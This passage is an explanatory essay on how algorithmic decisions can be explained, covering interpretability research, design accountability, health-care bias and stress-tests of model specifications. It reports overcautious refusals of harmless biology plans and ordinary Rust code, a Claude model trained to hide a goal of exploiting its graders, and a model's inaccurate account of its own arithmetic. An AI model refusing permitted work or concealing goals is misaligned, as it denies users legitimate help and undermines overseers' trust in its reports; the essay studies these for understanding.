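Two years later, Kording took the argument further with the AI researcher Timothy Lillicrap in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019). They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights. Researchers could inspect every one of them, yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

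Their reason is that some knowledge cannot be condensed. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found an equally short set of rules for Go. Everyday knowledge is even harder to condense, because so much of it is peculiar. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. A network with this knowledge must store it somewhere, and a summary short enough for a person to grasp would leave most of it out.

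Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend understanding a network through its architecture (how the units connect), its objective (the score that training tries to improve), its learning rule (how training changes the weights) and its data. The first three fit into a few pages of code, and although the data do not, a researcher can say where they came from.

This is an argument for explaining systems by their code, but it concerns the code that trains the model, not the code that makes decisions. For the lender's original formula, the training program might look like this:

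```
repeat many times:
    for each past loan:
        p = predicted probability of repayment
        error = repaid - p
        for each input (and a constant 1):
            weight = weight + 0.001 * error * input
```

Here `repaid` is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. When borrowers with missed payments fail to repay more often than the formula predicts, their errors have a negative sum, so over many loans the last line lowers the weight on missed payments. These lines explain how a weight such as −0.8 came about, which the six lines that refuse or grant a loan cannot do.

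But they would be the same if the lender had trained the model on records from a branch that treated women unfairly. The training code shows that the model will learn whatever pattern the records contain, but not which pattern that is. In Rotterdam, journalists had the code and the training data but still needed the model file to find out how sex affected the risk score.

Lillicrap and Kording were writing for scientists who want to understand a whole network and build better ones. An auditor often has a much narrower question, such as whether one fact influenced one decision, and answering it doesn't require compressing everything the network has learned about balloons. Lillicrap and Kording also accepted that researchers might some day find a language for describing trained networks compactly.

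### How researchers trace a computation

Mechanistic interpretability is an attempt to supply that language by finding the computations inside a trained model that produce its behaviour. One of its most detailed studies is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a simple example, they gave the model the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and investigated how it arrived at "Austin".

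1. They looked for units with a recognisable meaning. Single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things, so they trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled a feature by reading the texts that activate it. The active features here included some for Dallas, some for Texas and some for naming a capital.
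2. They calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final output, and removed the weak links. The resulting diagram, an attribution graph, had a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. A more direct path from Dallas to Austin ran alongside it.
3. They tested the diagram on the original model, because the second network only approximates it. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

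The last step is better evidence than Jonas and Kording could get by disabling transistors, because disabling a part shows only that the system needed it. Here the researchers replaced one part with another and got the answer their account predicted.

The result also differs from the feature attributions that divide a score among the inputs. Such a method could assign part of the score to "Dallas" and part to "capital", but none to Texas, because Texas is not in the input.

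### What happened when the model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the sum of 36 and 59, and found two paths running in parallel. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. In Marr's terms, this account is right about what the model computed but wrong about the procedure. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The finding agrees with the tests that check written reasons by changing the input and watching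 the output. It also identifies the procedure the model used, which those tests cannot do.

The labels on these features also apply outside simple sums. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model read a list of academic references and had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume. The journal began in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

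A medical example is closer to the decisions that people want explained. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision. Features inside the model for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had become active, although the prompt never mentioned the condition. The woman's pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by her blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits the gallbladder disorders it had also represented.

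A doctor could use an explanation like this, because it names a suspected condition and the facts that led to it. But this was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that it does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert. They estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, the diagrams covered a small fraction of what the model was doing and did not explain how it moves information from one word to another. According to Anthropic, understanding the result for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human work, and a loan file can run to thousands of words.

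### Are single neurons readable after all?

Lindsey and colleagues needed their second network because researchers had long believed that a single neuron means little by itself. In an image model, for example, one neuron responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons.

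Several groups challenged this in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from a model's ordinary neurons can be as compact as those built from learned features. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find some of that evidence.

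A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. He estimates that in the open language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Jobs that look unrelated often have a common history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the abbreviation "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata asks readers to treat the 90% as tentative, since it depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single job.

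In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) followed with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which studied a related model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they were testing, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using the description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. That test was fairly easy, because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and used its description to simulate it word by word, which repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation of this kind could have repaired. Some neurons had several unrelated functions.

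Part of the earlier confusion may come from labelling neurons only by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) also examines what neurons add to the output. One neuron in a Llama model is active when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. These topics have little in common, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Its automatically written description does not mention John, so an auditor who relied on it would have misunderstood the neuron. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

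Readable neurons do not guarantee a short explanation. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's switching-off test on 23 open models, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. But larger models needed more neurons for each word or piece of a word, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. An explanation of one output could therefore be clear in every line and still be too long for anyone to read, which is close to what Lillicrap and Kording predicted.

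In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods work on models whose architecture is not public, though some of the methods probably do. Many people now deal with such models, and outside auditors cannot look inside them without the company's help.

### When several explanations fit

Even a network small enough to examine completely may have no single internal explanation. Suppose a welfare office flags a claim when exactly one of two databases lists the claimant as employed. A system could check whether at least one database lists them and then rule out the case where both do. Or it could check separately whether only the first lists them and whether only the second does, and flag the claim if either is true.

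| First database | Second database | At least one | Both | First only | Second only | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The flags are identical whichever procedure the system follows, so they cannot show which one it uses. One would expect looking inside the model to settle the question.

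Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network that computes the same function, called exclusive or. The network had only two inner layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possibility. They used the two main strategies in the field.

The first strategy finds a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers with everything else removed, and then interprets it. The researchers found 85 such circuits. On average, there were about 536 ways to assign logical steps to a circuit's neurons, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total. The second strategy starts with a procedure and looks for places in the network where its steps could be happening, testing each match by intervention. The researchers tried two procedures, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

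Most of these explanations contradict one another. The second result is more worrying for the Dallas example, because interventions made that account persuasive, and here they did not identify a single procedure.

The median number of explanations found by the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000 as the network's inner layers grew from two neurons to five. Training the network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, which may be a good sign for language models, since they learn a great many tasks. Choosing only the simplest explanations still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

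Some explanations of a network's internals don't describe anything it learned. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis detected apparently meaningful brain activity because it did not correct for the number of comparisons being made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results from AI research, where several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The paper recommends testing every finding against explicit alternatives. A court that receives an internal explanation of a model could ask whether the same method would produce an equally convincing one for an untrained model.

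How much this matters depends on the question. Every correct account of the welfare system agrees that both databases affect the flag, so a claimant who wants to know whether the office used the second one can rely on any of them, even though they disagree about the steps in between. Méloux and colleagues mention a pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the system does and lets people control it. That may satisfy an engineer, but it is less satisfactory if a company and its accuser each bring an expert to court with a different explanation and both explanations pass the tests.

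### Questions a correct internal account would settle

Suppose researchers overcome these difficulties and produce a correct account of the lender's neural network. The law forbids the lender to use an applicant's sex, and the lender does not record it, but women still receive lower scores than men with similar finances. This could happen in at least two ways. The network may infer each applicant's sex from other facts, such as their first name, and lower the score for women. Or it may not represent sex at all but lower the score for part-time work, which more women than men do.

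The internal account would distinguish these cases, which statistics on results may not. It would also protect a lender whose network represents sex without using it. If an auditor suppresses the features for sex, as Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those for Texas, and no score changes, then the network had the information but it didn't affect the decisions. In the case of part-time work, the account would show what the network relied on, but whether that counts as using sex depends on what the rule means.

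With present methods, auditors can show that a network uses an attribute more easily than they can show that it doesn't. For example, they have strong evidence that a network uses a person's sex if they find a feature that represents it and altering that feature changes the network's decisions. But if they find no such feature, they may have missed it, because current diagrams leave out most of what a network does.

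People can also use an internal account to test claims about a system. If a refusal letter cites unstable employment, an auditor could check whether employment affected the score. Developers may also claim to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that most of the methods tested for removing knowledge useful in cyberattacks appeared to hide it instead. Anyone who only questioned such a model could have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that researchers trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the programs that scored its answers. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found features for it inside the model.

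### Questions it would leave open

Marr's first level covers both what a system computes and why, but the network contains only what it computes. The lender's network contains a procedure for predicting repayment, but not the lender's reasons for predicting it or for refusing everyone below 0.5. Likewise, a perfect account of Rotterdam's model would show how sex and language affected a risk score, but not whether a city should rank welfare recipients by suspicion.

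Looking inside the network doesn't show whether its input is accurate either. If the applicant's file contains another person's missed payments, an internal explanation will show the network processing them correctly.

In the dispute over COMPAS, access to the secret formula would have settled whether race still affected the scores after accounting for age and criminal record, but not which measure of fairness the courts should use.

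## Should explanations address design choices and the values behind them?

A regulator could ask the lender why it chose its cut-off, even though the reasons are not in its formula or network. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll argues that the same is true of every computer system. He was responding to critics and engineers who say that nobody can understand certain algorithms. He thinks they focus too much on the mechanism and overlook the people who decided it was good enough to use.

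### Kroll's argument from purpose

Kroll's argument rests on three premises:

1. People build software for a purpose, and their choices and assumptions limit what it does. This includes software that learns from data.
2. Whoever puts a system to use has judged it fit for that purpose, if only informally.
3. They had grounds for that judgement, such as test results or a target that the system met.

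Kroll concludes that outsiders can always demand and examine these grounds, however complicated the mechanism is. An advertising company, for example, may be unable to say why a person saw a particular advert, but it knows why it keeps paying for the system, because it measures clicks and profit. Kroll regards even its inability to explain the single advert as a result of how the company chose to build the system.

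He would therefore rather have companies disclose their assumptions, choices and tests than explain every output. Explanations of single decisions miss unfairness to groups, and a plausible explanation of a wrong answer can do harm by making people more likely to believe it.

The argument shows that reasons exist but leaves open whether outsiders can see them. Kroll admits that design information "generally is not available to the people who need it". He attributes this to the company's power over the applicant, who cannot make it hand over its records.

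The second premise is the weakest. Kroll describes teams that apply learning software to data without considering what the results should capture or what the system is for. Such a team may have made no judgement worth examining. Kroll calls this malpractice, which turns his description of how people build systems into a demand about how they should build them. The demand is still useful. If a regulator asks why the lender refuses applicants below 0.5 and hears that 0.5 was the software's default, the regulator has learned that nobody weighed the consequences.

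### Intensional and extensional understanding

Kroll borrows the terms "intensional" and "extensional" from logic. An intensional definition gives a rule for membership, such as "positive even numbers below ten", while an extensional definition lists the members, in this case 2, 4, 6 and 8. Someone with an intensional understanding of the lender's system knows its goals, the requirements the lender derived from them, and the mechanism meant to satisfy those requirements, while someone with an extensional understanding knows who applied, who got a loan and who repaid.

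Understanding a system's design can correct our understanding of its results, and vice versa. Designers cannot foresee everything. In a recession, for example, borrowers may behave differently from those in the training data, and this would show up only in the results. Results can also be puzzling until someone looks at the design. Kroll gives the example of the gap in COMPAS's error rates, which came partly from a design requirement that a score should mean the same risk for everyone.

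Source code is part of the mechanism, so it contributes to intensional understanding, but it leaves out the goals and requirements. In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll describes how the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself shortly after launch in 1996, a loss of about $370 million. Its software had tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it. A programmer could find that error in the code. But the routine that made the error was there to keep the rocket balanced on the ground and had no use after lift-off. Engineers had left it running in case the launch was briefly delayed, and according to the inquiry board, they had not fully understood what that decision implied.

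### Questions for the designers

Kroll wants demands for transparency to cover the whole design process, and he lists questions that outsiders should ask. A regulator could ask the lender these questions.

| Kroll's question | What the lender would have to disclose |
|---|---|
| Who determined the requirements, and how? | Whether managers, engineers or lawyers set the cut-off, and whether anyone spoke for applicants |
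| Which alternatives did they consider, and why did they reject them? | Whether they tried a formula without years at the address, and how well it predicted |
| Would every alternative have had the same bad effect? | Whether other facts about applicants would have led to fewer refusals in poor districts |
| How do they know that the system meets its requirements in practice? | How many borrowers with an estimated probability of 0.7 really did repay |

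The answers to the questions about alternatives have to come from people or from records such as design documents, specifications and tests, because a rejected design leaves no trace in the running system. Kroll values tests as records because programmers keep them up to date with the software and reviewers can read them alongside the code.

Some industries already work this way. Aircraft engineers begin with properties that must always hold, such as that moving a control produces a certain response in the wing, and derive detailed requirements from them. They may also write an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. Ordinary software companies often prefer to produce a working version quickly and then improve it. Kroll warns that such methods rarely require anyone to stop and review the goals. He finds poorly documented development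 remarkably common, even for systems that significantly affect people.

### When a readable rule has no obvious reason

Selbst and Barocas reach a similar position but start from a different problem, that of models people can read but whose rules make no intuitive sense. One of their examples is a model that predicted complications from pneumonia and linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Doctors could see that asthma did not protect patients. Those with asthma had survived more often because they noticed breathing problems early and hospitals treated them sooner.

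Doctors could correct this model because they already knew about asthma. Selbst and Barocas ask what those doctors would have done if the model had instead linked skin cancer to the risk of death. The doctors could not have dismissed the link as an error, but they would have had no explanation to support it. The same problem arises with the finding that employees who install their own web browser stay longer in their jobs. Describing such a pattern more clearly would not help anyone decide whether to use it.

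Selbst and Barocas suggest asking how a model's rule came about. They imagine a lender whose model uses social media data and refuses black applicants more often than white ones. The applicants sue, and their lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with credit. If she can only discuss the model, her answer is "the data says so". If she can also discuss its development, she may be able to show that her team tested the model with and without the social media data, and that including it reduced the racial gap. Or she may say that more intuitive facts would have predicted just as well but were too expensive to collect.

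The first answer is a good reason to keep the data. The second is debatable, because a court would have to decide how much the lender should spend to avoid a strange rule. Neither answer could have come from the model. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will remain hard to judge even with full records, but they expect the number of such models to fall considerably.

### The cut-off as a value choice

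The lender's cut-off shows how a value can enter a system as an ordinary number. Suppose the lender gains G when a borrower repays and loses L when a borrower defaults. If p is the probability of repayment, the lender's average profit from such a loan is

p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when

p > L/(L + G)

A cut-off of 0.5 therefore suits a lender that loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Few lenders are in that position, because a borrower who defaults may keep most of the money, while the lender earns only interest from one who repays. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the cut-off should be 4/5, or 0.8.

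For an applicant with an income of 40, five years at their address and one missed payment, the lender's formula gives z = 1.2 and p ≈ 0.77.

| Loss from a default (L) | Gain from a repaid loan (G) | Cut-off | Result when p is 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Granted |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | Refused |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | Granted |

Among 100 such applicants, about 77 would repay. If the lender gains 1 from each repayment and loses 4 on each default, lending to all of them would earn 77 and lose 92, so it turns them all away. The refusal is rational for the lender, although most of these applicants would have repaid.

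The calculation counts only the lender's money. Suppose it also counted a benefit of 2 to each borrower who repays, perhaps because the loan pays for a car that gets them to work. The cut-off would drop from 0.8 to 4/(4 + 1 + 2), or about 0.57, and the applicant would get the loan. Counting the harm that default does to borrowers would raise the cut-off again. The lender cannot determine from data about past loans whose gains and losses it ought to count.

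Selbst and Barocas list several goals a lender might have, such as minimising defaults, maximising profit or reaching people whom other lenders overlook. Minimising defaults cannot be the whole goal, since a lender could do that best by lending to nobody. A lender that wants to reach overlooked people might accept a lower cut-off than a lender maximising profit would, or send borderline cases to a loan officer. These lenders could all use the same formula for p.

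A predatory lender could also approve this applicant. In the table's last row the gain is twice as large, which a lender could achieve by charging the applicant more interest. Selbst and Barocas describe a lender that uses accurate predictions to find good borrowers in poorly served districts, then charges them more than their risk justifies because they have nowhere else to go. People can judge this practice without knowing anything about the model.

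### A health-care tool that predicted the wrong thing

Designers also have to choose what a system predicts. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to pick the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool, using the records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

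The tool gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%. The tool did not use race, but at the cutoff for automatic selection, black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure and worse kidney function than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that giving equally sick patients an equal chance of selection would have raised the black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

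The cause was that the tool's makers wanted to find patients who needed care, but trained it to predict how much their care would cost. Its predictions were accurate for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But because of unequal access to care, black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so accurate cost predictions understated how sick black patients were.

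To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| What the model predicts | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
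| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Because nothing else changed, the experiment is strong evidence that the target caused the disparity. Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of black patients in the top group, but it made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the hospital's aim is to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues regard predicting cost as reasonable on its face, since cutting costs was part of the programme's purpose and the whole industry did the same.

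The fault is visible only when someone compares what the tool predicts with what the hospital wanted it for. The code does not mention race. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have called the tool fair, and even a perfect account of the trained model would have described a good predictor of cost.

Disclosing the target would not have been enough, however. The target was hardly a secret, since a professional society of actuaries had assessed the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. Someone still had to measure patients' health and compare it with their scores, which is extensional work in Kroll's terms. The hospital's doctors did not make up for the choice of target either. Black patients were 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked people at random from each band of scores.

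The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same problem. At equal scores, black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the tool unchanged, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

### Design publicity

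*Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2021) describes what an organisation should publish so that the public can debate whether its decisions are justified. Its example is a stadium that uses face recognition at the entrance to keep out terrorists.

| Element | What the stadium would publish |
|---|---|
| Value transparency | Its aim of preventing attacks, and the limits it accepts, such as fair treatment and little disruption |
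| Translation transparency | How it turned these aims into something a computer can measure |
| Performance transparency | How it tested the system, on which pictures, and how often the system was wrong for each group |
| Consistency transparency | Proof that the same rule applied to everyone at the gate |

The health-care tool failed at the translation step, because its makers turned "needs care" into "will cost a lot". In the stadium example, the vendor trains the system to make as few mistakes as possible, which treats letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan. By the same reasoning as for the loan, the guards should then stop people only if they are more likely than not to be terrorists. If letting in a terrorist were 999 times worse, they should stop anyone whose probability of being one is above 1 in 1,000. Loi and colleagues expect security experts to object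 to the vendor's choice once they see it, which is the purpose of publishing it.

Consistency matters because a good rule does little to reassure people if the organisation makes private exceptions. Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital that allocates a scarce treatment by lottery but skips the draw when the head physician's son needs it. They suggest that organisations could prove consistency with the cryptographic methods proposed by Kroll and colleagues. They also want companies to announce when they retrain a model and to show that the improvement justifies treating later applicants differently from earlier ones.

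Loi and colleagues use these elements to justify individual decisions, including mistaken ones. They draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people's shares of goods are just if they result from just institutions, whatever the shares turn out to be. They argue that a decision is likewise fair if it follows from a justified rule that the organisation applies consistently. Predictions about people will often be wrong, and Loi and colleagues think a lender cannot make an exception for everyone who asks without defeating the purpose of the rule.

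This argument is more convincing for a lottery than for a loan. Performance figures for a lending system come mostly from people who received loans. If the lender turns away someone who would have repaid, nobody records the mistake, so the published error rate can be lower than the true rate.

Loi and colleagues criticise counterfactual explanations for not justifying the decision rule. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have got them the loan does not learn why income should count. Ganapini (2021), in a summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, replies that such explanations can still help people check whether something has gone wrong. The lender's published goals and average error rates, for example, would not reveal a mistake in one applicant's file.

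### What developers publish

AI developers already publish several kinds of design document. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, short reports on what a trained model is for, how its developers tested it and how well it works for different groups. Gebru and colleagues had earlier proposed datasheets for training data, which record why and how people collected the data and which uses they advise against. Such documents are only as useful as the tests they report. A model card for the health-care tool could have reported equal accuracy for black and white patients if it measured accuracy by how well the tool predicted costs.

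Makers of language models also write down how they want their models to behave, and use these texts in training. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer one that gives reasons for many of its principles. Both documents include goals and ways to rank them, so they are closer to what Kroll asks for than source code is.

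A system prompt, the text a company places before each conversation to steer the model, is more specific. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. The company said that someone had altered the prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing Grok's prompts. In July the published prompts included a new line instructing Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Grok then posted antisemitic messages, and xAI removed the line. Outsiders could see from the published prompts what had changed, but not how much the line had contributed to the messages. xAI later blamed a code update that had brought back old instructions.

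### Do models follow their specifications?

A specification describes how a company wants its model to behave, so someone has to test whether the model complies. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*.

1. They took a list of 3,307 values, such as diplomatic cooperation, that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph that promises the board a 50% saving from moving to the cloud, with no caveats.
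2. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests.
3. Another model graded how strongly each answer favoured each value, on a scale from 0 to 6. A wide spread of grades meant that the models disagreed.
4. For OpenAI's five models, three judge models read the whole Model Spec and decided whether each answer complied. The researchers went by the majority.

The judges could rule that an answer complied, that it did not, or that its compliance was ambiguous. In the table, "flagged" covers the last two rulings.

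| Sample of 1,000 requests | No answer flagged | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from all requests | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Drawn from requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The researchers wrote the requests to force a conflict, so these rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested, so the more lasting finding is about the document. If five models answer in different ways and the judges flag every answer, Zhang and colleagues suspect that no answer could have complied. They found such cases where the instruction to assume that users have good intentions conflicted with the safety rules, so a model violated the first by refusing or the second by helping. Faults shared by the models could also explain some of these failures, so the count alone does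 not prove that the text is contradictory.

The Model Spec also left a lot undecided. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others only refused. The judges passed all the answers, so the spec gave no reason to prefer the more helpful ones.

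The judges also often disagreed with each other. Any two reached the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time. One request was for a bank's complete method of assessing loan risk. The model replied that it had no access to a real bank's method and offered a simplified example. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet judged that this complied, because the answer was educational. OpenAI's o3 judged that it broke the rule on regulated advice, because it did not tell the user to consult a professional. After checking, Zhang and colleagues attributed most such disagreements to different readings of the text, not to carelessness. People might agree more often, but the study did not test that. It is hard to hold a company to a published rule if nobody can tell whether a given answer breaks it.

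### Incomplete and self-serving documents

A company writes its own design documents and can leave out what embarrasses it. If it expects a court to read them, its engineers may put less in writing. The lender could say that it chose 0.5 to be fair to applicants when nobody had thought about it.

Selbst and Barocas answer that a court need not rely on documents alone. In a lawsuit, lawyers can obtain internal records, compare them with the public version and question the engineers under oath. Even a false statement of purpose can be useful to a critic. Once a manufacturer has claimed that its tool finds the sickest patients, anyone with access to health records can test the claim, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Loi and colleagues want organisations to commit themselves to published reasons that other people can challenge, and do not expect those reasons to be complete or convincing.

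This reply works only if an outsider has the data or the legal power to check, so the objection still applies to a model card that nobody can test. Kroll also notes that a system can stay unaccountable even when all the evidence is available, because the authorities fail to act on it.

### Behaviour that nobody designed

Large trained models raise a harder problem, because they do things that nobody chose. Two refusals that Zhang and colleagues found show the difference. Claude 4 Opus refused to draw up a harmless study plan for synthetic biology. The design explains this refusal, because Anthropic had fitted the model with a filter against biological weapons that was too cautious. Several of the larger models also refused to write code that used the "unsafe" feature of the programming language Rust, which is a standard part of the language despite its name, though smaller models wrote it.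 Zhang and colleagues suspect that extra safety training had made the larger models overcautious, but no designer had decided that they should refuse ordinary Rust code.

In July 2025, xAI's new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Elon Musk's views when users asked for its opinion on a contested subject, though its system prompt did not tell it to. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and should match those of the company that made it. xAI then added a line to the prompt to stop this.

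In *Accountability in Computer Systems*, Kroll concedes that when developers leave the details of a rule to a learning system, the rule does not get even the basic checks that engineers and policymakers apply to rules they write themselves. It is also hard to disclose, because nobody set it in advance.

Kroll's claim in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no system is wholly inscrutable holds even if nobody chose a behaviour, because somebody chose to release the model, and outsiders can ask those responsible what tests they ran and which failures they were prepared to accept. Once xAI knew about the searches for Musk's views, whether to allow them became a design decision. Kroll doesn't expect developers to foresee everything. He compares them to doctors, whom courts judge by whether they took proper care, though in 2018 he thought hardly anyone had worked out what proper care means for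 software.

But he goes too far when he writes that information about design decisions "always fulfils the key requirements of a meaningful explanation". A user whose Rust request the model refused could read every document the developer had written and still not learn why. Finding out would take experiments on the model's inputs or its internals.

Kroll's first two premises are also harder to defend for general-purpose models. The lender built its formula to predict repayment, so the same people designed the system and judged it fit for lending. If the lender instead gives applicants' files to a general language model, the model's developer may never have considered loans. The developer's documents can then show at most that the model is suitable for broad use. The lender has to judge for itself whether the model is fit to assess borrowers, and may have to do so without knowing how the developer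 trained it.

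## How much of the explanation lies in the institution that uses the system?

A lender that buys a general language model still decides which files to put into it, which employee reads the result and what happens when an applicant complains. Many researchers who study technology in organisations think these arrangements need explaining as well as the model. In their view, a refusal results from people, rules and machines together, and the model is only one part.

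The best-known statement of this position is *Seeing without knowing* (2018), by the communication scholar Mike Ananny and the AI researcher Kate Crawford. They criticise the assumption that seeing inside a system lets people understand and control it, and list ten limits of transparency.

### Looking across a system

Careful disclosure could reduce several of the ten problems. An organisation can bury the important document among thousands of others, expose people whose privacy needs protecting, or describe a version of the system that it has already replaced. Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency often leaves individuals to find, read and act on the information themselves. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) repeats this warning for language models, because the burden is heaviest for people without technical training.

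Their point about power is harder to answer. Even good disclosure by the lender does little for applicants if nobody can make the lender change. Ananny and Crawford add that people may become cynical if they repeatedly see misconduct exposed without consequences. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, cites them as observing that organisations often keep bad practices unless the public or a government presses them to change.

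Ananny and Crawford therefore recommend looking across a system as well as inside it. For the lender, this means asking who ordered the score, who acts on it, who profits from it and who could stop it. They offer this more as a way of thinking than as a procedure. Other researchers have tried to work out what an organisation would have to produce.

### What doctors need to know about a diagnostic tool

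Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, consider a doctor who must decide whether to rely on a machine's diagnosis. Developers usually offer an accuracy score or a list of the features that most influenced the result. Theunissen and Browning argue that these mean little to a doctor who doesn't know whether the developers understood the conditions in which doctors work.

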